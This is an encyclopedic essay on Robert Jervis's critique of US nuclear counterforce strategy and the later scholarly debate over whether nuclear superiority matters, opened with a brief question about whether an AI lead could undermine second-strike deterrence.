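# Robert Jervis's "The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy" and whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

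## What nuclear strategy was Jervis attacking?

*The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* is a book by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, published by Cornell University Press in 1984. Jervis argued that nuclear weapons had changed what military force can achieve, but that the United States was still planning for nuclear war with pre-nuclear ideas. He held that because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could protect itself from the other, military advantage no longer mattered as much as American planners thought.

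The argument matters again because of artificial intelligence. Writers on AI now ask whether a large lead in the technology could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed states. A state that can still destroy its attacker's cities is hard to coerce, however far behind it is in other ways. But Jervis's conclusions hold only while both sides can retaliate, and an AI lead might threaten that ability.

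Jervis (1940–2021) taught at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, before joining Columbia University in 1980, according to his American Academy of Arts and Sciences profile. He became known for his work on how leaders misread one another, especially *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). That work prepared him well to study nuclear strategy, because a deterrent works only through what the other side believes.

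### Deterrence and vulnerability

A state deters an adversary by persuading it that it would lose more than it gained by acting. The state can threaten punishment, which means destroying things the adversary values, whether or not it can stop the attack. Or it can threaten denial, which means stopping the attack so that the adversary doesn't get what it wanted. Before 1945 the two usually went together, because an army generally had to beat the enemy's army before it could do much harm to the society behind it. Nuclear-armed bombers and missiles separated them, because a country about to lose a war could now destroy the winner's cities. As early as 1946, in lines quoted in The New York Review of Books, the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that armed forces had existed to win wars, but that from then on their chief purpose must be to avert them.

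The threat of punishment deters an enemy only if enough weapons would survive its first strike to carry out the threat. A second-strike capability is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker after absorbing its nuclear attack. Submarines at sea are the standard example of a force that can provide it. When two states both have this capability and neither can protect itself from the other, they are in a state of mutual vulnerability. One state can have more warheads, or more accurate ones, without ending that condition.

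The term mutual assured destruction, or MAD, has caused a good deal of confusion because it is used for both a condition and a policy. *Tilting Toward Thanatos* (Beres, 1981), an early critique of the strategy that Jervis would attack, defined MAD as a condition in which two adversaries find themselves. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* treats it as a crude policy of answering an attack with revenge. Harold Brown, secretary of defense under President Jimmy Carter, accepted the condition as a fact but rejected the policy of relying on it. He thought that neither superpower could escape devastation in an all-out war, but that the threat of such a war was not enough to deter every lesser attack.

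His alternative relied on counterforce, which means targeting an enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons, rather than its cities. Counterforce belongs mainly to deterrence by denial, though some of its advocates also hoped it would reduce damage to their own country.

### From assured destruction to Presidential Directive 59

In the 1960s the Pentagon under Robert McNamara judged whether its nuclear forces were adequate by "assured destruction", the share of the Soviet Union they could destroy after a Soviet first strike. *Deterrence* (Amadae, 2015), a critical history of these doctrines, gives the criterion as 33 per cent of the Soviet population. A White House staff study of early 1969 estimated that the forces could kill 40 per cent, or 90 million people, in retaliation, more than the criterion required.

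The actual war plan was different. Burr (2005) reconstructs it from declassified papers in *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*. The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, gave the president five options, three pre-emptive and two retaliatory. Every option targeted Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces outside the cities. Larger options added conventional forces, and the largest added 70 per cent of the urban-industrial sector. In 1971 the smallest option required some 3,200 bombs and warheads. Two years later, the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* put the smallest at 2,500 and noted that no national policy document set objectives for anything more limited. So American planners had aimed at military targets all along, but the president had no way to use his strategic forces without firing thousands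 of warheads.

Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger were first briefed on the plan on 27 January 1969, a week after the inauguration. They thought its options were not credible as threats and could not be used in the crises they expected. A new policy took five years to produce. In National Security Decision Memorandum 242, of January 1974, Nixon ordered a range of limited options. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy for Planning the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* summarised the aim as ending a war on acceptable terms at the lowest feasible level of conflict. Planners would spare some targets that Soviet leaders valued, so that those leaders still had something to lose and a reason to stop. James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, argued that the Soviet missile build-up had undercut assured destruction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger’s Limited Nuclear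 Options* (2006) quotes his demand for choices "other than suicide or surrender".

Carter's staff thought that little had come of this. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), a collection of documents with commentary by William Burr, covers this history. In March 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told him that most of the new options were still massive. Carter ordered a review that summer. Leon Sloss, a former State Department official, led the targeting study and finished it in November 1978. Brown explained the reasoning publicly two months later. He called it the countervailing strategy, as Brzezinski reminded the president in *Nuclear Employment Policy* (1980). Carter signed the formal order, Presidential Directive 59, on 25 July 1980.

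The opening section of the White House's *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (1980) names deterrence as the most fundamental objective. American forces had to make an adversary considering aggression recognise that "no plausible outcome would represent a victory on any plausible definition of victory." If deterrence failed, the United States had to be able to fight well enough to keep the enemy from achieving its war aims and to make it lose more than it gained.

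Much of the rest of the directive concerns how to do this. Carter told planners to aim a first response mainly at military and control targets: nuclear forces, command posts, armies (including those on the move) and the industry that supplied them. He wanted staffs that could design new strikes at short notice, and a reserve of weapons likely to survive into the later stages of a war. Brzezinski's military aide William Odom, who did most of the drafting, envisioned a cycle of "look-shoot-look", in which reconnaissance finds a target, a weapon strikes it and reconnaissance checks the result. The directive also provided for a prepared option to launch vulnerable missiles on warning of an attack. White House staff had objected that this was very dangerous, but Brown insisted on it.

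Newspapers reported the directive within two weeks, which is how Secretary of State Edmund Muskie learned it existed. Officials then disagreed about how new it was. Brown called it evolutionary. Brzezinski privately called it the third major revision of American doctrine since the Second World War and wanted public credit for it. Walter Slocombe, a deputy under secretary of defense, sided with Brown. When a congressman asked him what had changed, he answered, "Not a great deal is different, sir" (House Armed Services Committee, *Classified Briefing on Strategic Doctrine*, 1980). The declassified record supports Brown and Slocombe on the choice of targets. The plan to hunt moving armies with strategic weapons was newer and explains some of Brzezinski's enthusiasm.

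Ronald Reagan replaced Carter's directive in October 1981 but kept its core. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 13* again requires forces that can deny the Soviet Union a military victory at any level of conflict. Its language is tougher, stating that the United States and its allies "must prevail" after a nuclear attack and that the forces must be fit for a nuclear war of indefinite duration. This difference matters, because Brown had publicly disclaimed any plan to win even a limited nuclear war. But both directives require the ability to block the enemy at every level, so Jervis (1984) had good grounds for describing Reagan's policy as essentially the same as Carter's in *The Madness beyond MAD*, an article drawn from the book.

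### The case for the countervailing strategy

Brown gave the strategy its fullest public defence in the Department of Defense annual report of January 1981. The United States had about 9,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,000. An all-out exchange against military and economic targets might kill between 20 and 165 million Americans and between 23 and 100 million Soviet citizens, depending on the assumptions. Brown thought a threat against Soviet cities might have deterred a wide range of attacks when only the United States could do such damage, but could not do so at parity. He described the idea of relying on that threat alone as long dead.

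Officials worried most about a Soviet attack on American missile silos alone. By Brown's figures, it could kill 2 to 22 million people within 30 days, but most American cities would still be standing. If the president could respond only by destroying Soviet cities, he would bring about the destruction of his own, and Soviet leaders might reasonably bet that he would hold back. Slocombe told the committee that it would be wrong to leave the United States with no choice except surrender or all-out attack. With smaller options, a president could punish the Soviet Union for a limited attack without guaranteeing the loss of American cities, so the threat to use them would be easier to believe. The same reasoning applied to an invasion with tanks or the use of a few battlefield weapons. The strategy therefore required the United States to be able to oppose the Soviet Union successfully at any level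 of aggression it might choose.

The second argument for the strategy was about Soviet beliefs. Brown wrote that Soviet military doctrine seemed to allow for a long nuclear war and to make military forces the first targets, and that some in the Soviet Union seemed to consider victory at least theoretically possible. He also thought Soviet leaders valued their own survival and control of the state at least as much as the lives of their population, except when losses reached the scale of a general war. Brown and Slocombe could plan around these views without sharing them. Slocombe said the task was to deter the Soviet leadership, and that people who already believed in assured destruction did not need to be deterred.

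The strategy's premise about Soviet military thinking has not held up well. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading Soviet specialist, warned in September 1980 that Washington might be reading too much into Soviet military writings, and that American writings could give Moscow the same impression of the United States. Burr reports that studies since the Cold War support Shulman, finding that Soviet military leaders had no working definition of victory and little confidence that their country would survive a nuclear war.

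If war came anyway, Brown hoped to stop it early. American strikes would hurt the enemy but spare some of its military, economic and political assets, which it would then have reason to negotiate to protect. This required command posts and communications that would keep working under attack. It also required someone in Moscow to negotiate with, but the options for destroying the Soviet leadership could leave no one. Brown saw the difficulty and replied that having a capability did not oblige anyone to use it.

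Brown remained "highly skeptical" that the two sides could control a limited exchange, and Slocombe told the committee that escalation would probably be "essentially uncontrollable". Odom disagreed. He imagined days and weeks of searching for worthwhile targets, with both sides too aware of their vulnerability and dwindling stocks to escalate quickly. Brown argued that even a small chance of limiting the catastrophe was worth preparing for, and that a government that assumed failure would be abdicating its responsibility.

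Critics have often taken the strategy for a plan to fight and win a nuclear war. Amadae writes that by the time Carter left office, he had committed the country to being ready to fight and prevail in a prolonged nuclear conflict. Brown was still disputing such readings three decades later, when he called Burr's interpretation of the declassified papers "badly flawed" in *A Countervailing View* (2012). Jervis described the strategy as one of counterforce, concerned with how to fight many kinds of war, but he agreed with its defenders that its goal was to deter wars, not to seek them. He objected that its makers had misjudged what deters.

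### The defence of Western Europe

Deterring an attack on Western Europe was in some ways harder than deterring one on the United States, since few people doubted that a president would retaliate if American cities were destroyed. Under the NATO doctrine of flexible response, the allies reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first if their conventional defence failed, and the American strategic arsenal backed that threat. Sloss's review, in a passage released through the National Security Archive, described the threat to escalate as central to the alliance's strategy. Carter likewise expected nuclear forces to help deter non-nuclear attacks.

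In a 1979 speech, Kissinger said it was absurd to rest the defence of the West on a threat of mutual suicide, a view many officials shared. He had himself repeated the American nuclear guarantee at the NATO council, but he now believed that what he had said there could not be true. Jervis quotes the speech and notes that McNamara agreed with Kissinger on this point but disputed most of his other ideas about strategy.

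The countervailing strategy was supposed to repair the guarantee by giving an American president a range of smaller strikes, so that he could defend Europe without immediately destroying cities. Brown presented the policy to the allies in those terms at a meeting in Norway in June 1980. The allies wanted a believable threat, but talk of fighting a nuclear war made them nervous because much of it would be fought on their territory. NZPA's *U.S. tries to calm N-strategy worries* reported that, after the leak, Brown wrote to their defence ministers that the United States had "no desire to fight a nuclear war". Slocombe also did not think that clever nuclear options could make up for weak conventional forces. The guarantee still required Soviet leaders to believe that an American president would begin a nuclear exchange over West Germany even though American cities were vulnerable to retaliation.

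## Why did Jervis call that strategy illogical?

Jervis thought that more nuclear options could not repair the American guarantee to Europe. Schlesinger had said that with limited options the United States would not be "self-deterred". Jervis answered in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*, an article from the winter of 1979–80, that the fear of Soviet retaliation was what deterred the United States, and would still do so even if the two arsenals matched exactly.

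The book grew out of that article. Thirty years later, scholars looked back at his work in a set of essays, Francis Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*. In his reply, Jervis recalled that a job for the CIA had exposed him to official analyses he found superficial. He begins the book with what nuclear weapons changed, then discusses how strategists tried to escape that change, and then examines the countervailing strategy.

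### Means and ends

Jervis opened his 1984 article by calling a rational strategy for using nuclear weapons a contradiction in terms. He meant that the destruction would be out of proportion to anything a state could gain. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he made this more precise by distinguishing two senses of winning a war. A country may end up better off than it was before the war, or only better off than if it had made the concessions that would have avoided it. Britain and France did not profit from the Second World War, but they did better by fighting than if the Nazis had won. An all-out nuclear war would leave both sides worse off in both senses. Earlier strategists had called this "mutual kill", as opposed to "overkill".

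American officials had often compared how badly a war would damage each country. In 1968 Brown, then secretary of the Air Force, worried that the Soviet Union might not be deterred if it expected to recover from a war several times faster than the United States. A secret White House memorandum of 1972 called for forces that would leave the United States in visibly better shape than its enemy. Jervis called this view "remarkably apolitical". Officials who held it never asked whether what the two countries were fighting over was worth the damage.

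It followed that a state's ability to deter does not depend on having more weapons than the other side. Once a state has enough weapons that would survive an attack to destroy the other's cities, a larger stockpile makes no difference, and both sides can have enough at the same time. Jervis therefore expected nuclear weapons to weaken the security dilemma, in which the arms that make one state safer make its neighbours less safe. If one side bought more than it needed, the other had no reason to match it.

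### Conventionalization

Jervis called the strategists' mistake "conventionalization". In the 1984 book, he defines it as trying to understand the present world by "employing the intellectual tools of the prenuclear era" (quoted by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald in Gavin's roundtable). The countervailing strategy fits the definition, because blocking the enemy at every level made sense only when an army that stopped an invader also protected the cities behind it. By 1980, even if the United States had stopped every Soviet division in Germany, the Soviet Union could have destroyed New York the same day.

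Jervis's argument is clearest in the case that worried officials most, a Soviet attack on American missile silos. If Soviet commanders fired 200 missiles carrying 2,000 warheads and destroyed most American land-based missiles, the ratio of remaining missiles would move in their favour. Jervis asked what they could then do that they could not do before, since the United States could still destroy their cities with its remaining weapons. He pointed out that the attacker in a war of attrition against weapons gains nothing useful until near the end, when it has destroyed so many that its own cities are safe. Until then, the "losing" side can do almost as much damage as it could on the first day. He even suggested that a president might defeat the attack by not responding, though he conceded that this sounded bizarre and might have drawbacks if a land war in Europe were under way.

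Such a war would also stay limited only if the enemy chose restraint. Soviet planners would have to trust an American president to spare their cities after an attack that had killed millions of Americans. If the United States struck first to save Europe, its planners would have to trust Soviet leaders to respond calmly. Soviet military writers stressed pre-emption and denied that nuclear war could be limited. Jervis noticed that the Americans who most wanted Washington to take those writers seriously ignored them on this point. Many of these Americans also believed that battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe would lead too easily to all-out war, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the superpowers could trade limited strikes on each other's homelands.

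This is a strong argument against expecting to gain anything from a counterforce war. It is weaker against Brown's more modest hope of stopping a war early, because an enemy might hold back to save its remaining cities, as an American president would. But that restraint would come from fear of losing them, and a better missile ratio would do little to produce it.

### Escalation dominance and competition in risk-taking

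Brown was asking for something close to escalation dominance, the ability to prevail at each level of fighting so that the enemy gains nothing by raising the level. Jervis held that this was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a state to get what it wanted. Soviet leaders facing stronger NATO armies might attack anyway if they thought the allies would back down rather than let the fighting spread to allied cities. And Soviet leaders who were certain of victory in Germany might hold back because they feared the war would reach Moscow. The military balance would determine what they did only if there were no chance of escalation.

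Jervis thought the outcome depended instead on competition in risk-taking, a contest won by the side more willing to run a shared risk of all-out war, whatever the military balance. He took the idea from the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling. No president could convincingly promise to destroy his own country over Berlin, but he could take a step that might lead to that. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. In a 1961 memo on the Berlin crisis, which Gavin describes, Schelling advised President Kennedy to plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". A nuclear strike would be meant to raise the risk Soviet leaders faced, so the military value of the target hardly mattered.

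Jervis went further than Schelling, who had written that military superiority helped somewhat in such a contest. Jervis objected that Schelling offered no argument for this. He also countered with Schelling's own point that if a clash between a squad and a division can start an unintended war, the squad is as potent as the division for the threats that count.

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it will run in order to prevail. A simple formula shows what this depends on. It is an illustration and not Jervis's own. Let W be the value to a state of prevailing, C the value of conceding and D the value of catastrophe, and suppose that the opponent will give way if catastrophe does not come first. A state that stands firm at a risk p can expect (1 − p)W + pD.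 That is better than conceding as long as

p < (W − C) / (W − D)

With W = 10, C = 0 and D = −90, the state stands firm while the risk is below 10 per cent. If it buys counterforce weapons and defences that cut the damage to −80, the threshold rises only to 11 per cent. If the damage stays at −90 but the stake W doubles to 20, the threshold rises to 18 per cent. Making concession more painful has a similar effect. If C falls to −10 while the stake and damage keep their original values, the threshold is 20 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a modest cut in an enormous loss may matter less than how much a state cares about the dispute.

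Jervis thought this favoured the United States in Europe, because a state usually values keeping what it has more than its challenger values taking it. Resolve, as Jervis uses the term, depends on the issue, so the American withdrawal from Vietnam did not show that the United States would give way over Germany. Powell adds that if both sides knew who had more resolve, the side with less would never start a crisis. The two sides compete in taking risks only when each thinks the other may back down first, and even then they raise the risk reluctantly.

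Jervis still saw a use for limited nuclear strikes. A state might hit an isolated base, a command post or even a city to inflict pain, show that it would accept pain in return and raise the risk of all-out war. He called these demonstration attacks. They need few warheads, and both sides can have enough at the same time, so they gave the United States no reason to match the Soviet arsenal.

### The stability-instability paradox

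The best argument against Jervis came from a problem that the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1965, now known as the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight smaller ones. In Europe, the paradox implied that the Soviet ability to retaliate would cancel the American nuclear threat and leave the Soviet army free to use its advantage on the ground. Officials who wanted the countervailing strategy could argue that mutual vulnerability had made stronger defences necessary.

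Jervis accepted that the problem was real but denied that anyone could neatly separate a small war from a large one. Messages go astray, subordinates fail to carry out complicated orders, and leaders misjudge each other. Soviet leaders knew this as well as American leaders did, and even a very small chance of losing everything could outweigh what they might gain in Germany. Stability therefore came partly from the belief that, in Jervis's words, "things could somehow get out of control".

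For this to work, escalation has to be possible but not certain. If the first shot were sure to destroy both countries, a threat to fire it over Germany would be hard to believe. According to the publisher's summary of his book, Jervis insists that escalation would be almost inevitable, but in 1988 he wrote only that nobody could dismiss the possibility.

Charles Glaser, a specialist in nuclear strategy, agrees in Gavin's roundtable that the extreme form of the paradox is unrealistic, because the chance of escalation is never zero. But he thinks Jervis went too far in treating the ability to stop a conventional attack as though it had little use. Glaser seems right, because an attacker who expects to lose the battle has less to gain by risking catastrophe.

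A harder problem is that Jervis's answer relies on a danger that neither government wants. Anything that makes accidental war less likely also removes some of the fear that protects Europe. Jervis acknowledged this in Gavin's roundtable. He said that too little stability could cause an accidental war, while too much could undercut the guarantee to the allies, so the possibility of inadvertent war was "a necessary feature". He thought the fear of war would be stabilising as long as war was not too likely and neither side had much reason to strike first. But nobody can measure how likely war is, and he offered no way to tell when the risk had become too high.

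There is good evidence that leaders felt this fear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union, and Kennedy said that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell quotes, concluded that leading American officials believed war could come without either side deciding to start it, and accepted some risk of this to pressure Moscow.

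It is less clear whether the fear stops a determined challenger. Jervis cited Alexander George and Richard Smoke's finding that leaders who challenged a deterrent almost always believed they could calculate and control the risks. He thought this supported his argument, because the speed of nuclear escalation makes such confidence harder to hold. But the finding also means that deterrence is weakest against a leader who is confident anyway. The evidence from India and Pakistan is mixed. Tannenwald reports in Gavin's roundtable that some scholars blame Pakistan's nuclear weapons, acquired in 1998, for more provocations over Kashmir, while others note that Pakistan has won no territory there. The paradox could explain the provocations, and Jervis's answer could explain why they haven't changed much.

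### Objections and advice

Schlesinger challenged critics like Jervis to explain how a few more American weapons could upset a nuclear balance that was supposedly so stable. Jervis replied that the weapons were expensive and could mislead both sides. A government that prepares for limited nuclear war, and talks about it persuasively, may convince itself and its enemy that such a war is manageable. The first strikes might then be less likely to fall on cities, but a nuclear war of some kind would become more likely, and it could still escalate. Accurate American missiles would also threaten Soviet silos and give Moscow a reason to attack those missiles first. Jervis admitted in Gavin's roundtable that he had not given Schlesinger's objection his full attention.

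Part of the answer is that a threat's effect depends on the adversary. In *Le débat sur les notions de dissuasion et de sécurité*, an article on theories of deterrence, Jervis (1989) explained that threats can restrain an expansionist state but can worsen conflict with one that is arming out of fear. Governments find it very hard to tell which kind they face.

Other critics said that the Soviet Union did not accept mutual vulnerability. Jervis agreed that Soviet generals prepared to fight and win, but that was their job, and American generals often sounded the same. Preparing for war need not mean being willing to risk one, just as people who buy a lot of car insurance are not usually planning to drive recklessly. Soviet leaders could dislike being vulnerable and still understand that they were. Even if they came to believe that a war against weapons could be controlled, they could not safely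 start one while the United States convincingly denied that it would stay controlled.

Jervis was less convincing about how a Soviet lead would look to others. Some officials granted that a lead had no military use but feared it would impress other governments. Jervis answered that few foreign leaders followed the details, and that the United States supplied most of the information and ideas they used to judge the balance. Washington could therefore simply tell them the lead was meaningless. But this required American officials to say something many of them did not believe. Jervis later conceded in Gavin's roundtable that a deterrent depends on what the adversary thinks, and that limited options therefore had some political use if they impressed Soviet leaders, even if carrying them out would have been a disaster.

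Jervis's policy advice was fairly modest. The United States should stop trying to match the Soviet Union on every measure of nuclear strength. It should keep some limited options for demonstrations, because relying only on the threat to cities might be too dangerous, but it should say little about them and treat them as a last resort. Jervis did not promise that this would always work. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 knowing that they could not win an all-out war, because they expected the Americans to settle for a limited one and thought the alternative was the end of Japan as they knew it. More American weapons would not protect against a similar mistake by Soviet leaders.

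### The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution

In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis expanded his criticism of one strategy into a general theory of how states behave when neither side can protect itself. The book's best-known claim is that MAD is "a fact, not a policy". Even if a president ordered limited strikes or aimed only at military targets, the country's cities would remain just as vulnerable.

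Jervis also described what should happen if the theory was right, in a passage that several writers quote in Gavin's roundtable. The superpowers would stay at peace, and crises between them would be rare. Neither would press its bargaining advantages to the limit, and the status quo would be fairly easy to keep. Political outcomes would have little to do with either the nuclear or the conventional balance.

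The Cold War fits the first two predictions well. By Jervis's count in 1988, the superpowers had gone more than 25 years without a severe crisis, unless one included 1973. But the long peace might have had other causes. The political scientist John Mueller argued that modern societies and the destructiveness of conventional war would have kept the peace even without nuclear weapons. Jervis replied that conventional wars can be short and do the winner little harm, as Germany showed in 1939–40 and Israel in 1967, so a leader without nuclear enemies can always hope for a quick victory. This is a good reason to think nuclear weapons helped keep the peace, though one rivalry cannot prove it. Jervis also warned that states deeply unhappy with their position might fight even under mutual vulnerability.

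The claim about political outcomes is more open to dispute, and Matthew Kroenig and others have since challenged it. It was also awkward for Jervis that American leaders kept buying the weapons he called pointless. He maintained in Gavin's roundtable that in crises and negotiations they had still acted on the belief that all-out war would be a disaster. But he acknowledged a tension between describing how states behave and telling them how they ought to, which he had played down at the time because he wanted to win the argument over policy.

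This argument depends on both sides being able to retaliate. In 1989 Jervis expected them to keep that ability, because neither superpower would let the other gain a decisive advantage and the Soviet Union could develop the important systems that the West had. Austin Long, another contributor to Gavin's roundtable, objects that states can lose a second-strike capability. Jervis agreed that he and others had "simply assumed" both sides could easily keep theirs.

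The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption. With the original stake of 10, a state that could cut the damage from −90 to −10 would stand firm up to a risk of 50 per cent instead of 10 per cent. If it could carry out a disarming first strike, an attack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate, D would rise towards zero and the threat of retaliation would no longer give it a reason to concede.

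## Does nuclear superiority matter if some retaliation would survive?

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, titled his 2018 book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* as a direct answer to Jervis. Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues (2019) published three reviews of it, with Kroenig's reply, in *Roundtable 10-25*. Despite the title, Kroenig agrees with Jervis that states are reluctant to attack anyone with a second-strike capability, and that the more resolved side tends to win a nuclear crisis. But he thinks Jervis left out part of what makes a state resolved. A state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a higher risk of one, so a stronger arsenal should help it get its way.

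Kroenig believes this matters especially to the United States, which has promised to defend more than thirty allies and may have to take nuclear risks for any of them. He also asks why, if Jervis was right, American governments kept thousands of warheads when a few dozen on submarines would have been enough to retaliate.

### The crisis data

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, had already tested the idea on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, comprising 52 pairings of a state with an opponent. He counted the state with more warheads as superior and recorded whether each side achieved its basic goals. In a blog post that year, *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, he reported a success rate of 53 per cent for superior states and 15 per cent for inferior ones. At least one superior state succeeded in 11 of the 20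 crises, and at least one inferior state succeeded in 4. The pattern held when he controlled for conventional strength and for how states choose which crises to enter.

According to the abstract of the book's statistical chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, states with nuclear superiority are over ten times more likely to succeed in a crisis. Their raw success rate is only three and a half times that of other states, so the larger figure presumably comes from Kroenig's statistical model.

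Eleven against four is a noticeable difference, but a few disputed cases could remove much of it. Glaser, one of the reviewers, would drop five of the American-Soviet crises, including the Congo in 1964 and Angola in 1975, because nuclear war was too remote to affect anyone's decisions. He adds that the serious ones, such as Berlin and Cuba, came before mutual vulnerability was clearly established. Kroenig replies that dropping mild crises would bias the test, since some may have stayed mild because the weaker side looked at the nuclear balance and backed down. That is possible, but he would need evidence that leaders in the Angolan case thought about the balance. Kroenig concedes that there are few crises from the height of the Cold War, the ones that would test Jervis's argument.

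Critics also dispute how he measured superiority. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that the result was no longer statistically significant when they counted allies' warheads toward each state's total. Kroenig objected that in the Suez crisis of 1956 the United States was pressing Britain and France to withdraw, so its arsenal did little to help them. When he instead removed states with a nuclear-armed protector, the result held.

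A simple count also ignores how many warheads are ready to fire. McGinnis-Welsh (2024), in *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, reports that David Logan reran the analysis with other measures and found that superiority had no significant effect. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, found that a second-strike capability predicted success, while a larger arsenal did not reliably predict it. This result would favour Jervis, but their study also covered very few crises.

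Even a solid correlation would leave the cause uncertain. A government that cares a great deal about prevailing may build more weapons and also stand firmer in a crisis, so its resolve could explain both the arsenal and the victory. Rachel Whitlark, another reviewer, suggests that leaders' appetite for risk might explain the pattern. Kroenig grants that researchers can't assign nuclear superiority at random, and calls his study the best available answer, though an imperfect one.

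Sechser and Fuhrmann studied about 200 coercive threats, meaning demands to change the status quo backed by military force, made between 1918 and 2001, according to CNAS (2014), a defence think tank. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than others. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, a Stimson Center report, Preble and Ruiz (2026) cite a starker result from Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book: states with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for states without nuclear weapons.

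In another post, Kroenig (2013) argued that something must be wrong with the data, because some tests implied that weakness helps a state coerce others. One reader suggested that weak states might pick only the fights they expect to win, but Kroenig answered that the paper had ruled this out. He also doubted that anyone can cleanly separate coercion from deterrence. For example, whether Kennedy was trying to change the situation in Cuba or preserve it depends on whether one compares it with the situation after the Soviet missiles arrived or before.

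The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig's cases mix states that were making demands with states that were resisting them, while Sechser and Fuhrmann look only at demands. According to *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of recent books on the nuclear revolution, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons and nuclear superiority help states deter but not coerce, largely because defenders care more. This supports Jervis's view that the side protecting what it has enjoys an advantage, but not his claim that superiority is useless, since they find that it has some value for deterrence. Lauren Sukin, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), also finds that superiority has often failed to deliver what its supporters promised.

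### Four crises

Preble and Ruiz distrust counts of crises and reexamine the records of the four that Kroenig studied in detail. On Cuba, Kroenig relies on a memo in which General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told McNamara that the United States had the strategic advantage and that this was "no time to run scared". Preble and Ruiz answer that the decision was Kennedy's. On 16 October 1962 he asked what difference the missiles in Cuba made, since "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." He then secretly traded American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet withdrawal. He later told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone, believed to number about two dozen, would have been a substantial deterrent to him.

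These remarks are awkward for Kroenig because the American lead in 1962 was enormous. But they don't show how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, saw the balance, and he was the one who publicly gave up his missiles. Kroenig points out that Khrushchev had sent them to make the United States more vulnerable, which suggests that the balance mattered to him.

Even specialists disagree about the nuclear balance during the Cuban missile crisis. Bell and Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) used Cuba as a main example. In *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2019), two critics replied that Bell and Macdonald had wrongly concluded that the United States had no military incentive to use nuclear weapons first. If the best-documented nuclear crisis is this hard to code, the others in Kroenig's data should be treated with some caution.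 The most dangerous moment in the Cuban crisis may have had nothing to do with the balance. While American ships were dropping depth charges, a Soviet submarine commander ordered the launch of a nuclear torpedo, and a superior officer on board refused to agree.

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards, killing 31, although the Soviet Union had a far stronger nuclear force. Moscow answered with force and nuclear threats, and by September China had agreed to talks it had been resisting. Kroenig counts this as a rare success for nuclear coercion. Preble and Ruiz reply that China conceded nothing of substance and that the border dispute outlasted the Soviet Union. Kroenig seems partly right, because getting an unwilling enemy to negotiate is a small achievement. But China's nuclear force was new and rudimentary, so the case is weak evidence about two states that can each destroy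 the other.

The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 tests Jervis's argument most directly, because both superpowers could retaliate by then, but it is also one of the least clear cases. Kroenig argues that an American lead of nearly two to one in warheads helped deter Soviet intervention. Preble and Ruiz find no evidence that it did, and think both governments had enough ordinary military and diplomatic reasons to be careful. They also argue that Soviet doctrine on intervention covered only socialist states, but this is weak evidence of what Moscow would have done for Egypt.

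The last case is the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. Pakistan started it despite probably having less material for warheads. T. Negeen Pegahi, the third reviewer, notes that India had opened other fronts after a similar incursion in 1965, but in 1999 it drove the intruders back and forbade its forces to cross the line dividing Kashmir. Kroenig accepts that Pakistan's attack went against his theory, but he says the theory is probabilistic and points out that India still got what it wanted. Preble and Ruiz doubt that either country reliably knew which of them was ahead.

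Preble and Ruiz show that Kroenig's cases are weaker than he claims. Their conclusion that superiority has never helped is less persuasive, because they also insist that each crisis is too particular to support general laws. They also consider only the deterrence of attacks on a state's own territory, whereas Kroenig thinks superiority is most valuable for protecting allies.

### Why American leaders kept competing

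Brendan Green makes a stronger version of the historical case against Jervis in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020). Green studied declassified papers from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations and concluded that the superpowers did not seem to believe in the nuclear revolution. *Just Like Yesterday?* describes his explanation as a mixture of technology, military operations and domestic politics. How well each side's weapons would survive an attack varied over time and from one system to another. A state that disrupted its enemy's command network might gain time to destroy more weapons, and its defences might then cope with a disorganised retaliation. Green argues that leaders could not take mutual vulnerability for granted and had political reasons to keep competing even while it lasted, though he does not claim that such an attack would have been easy or attractive.

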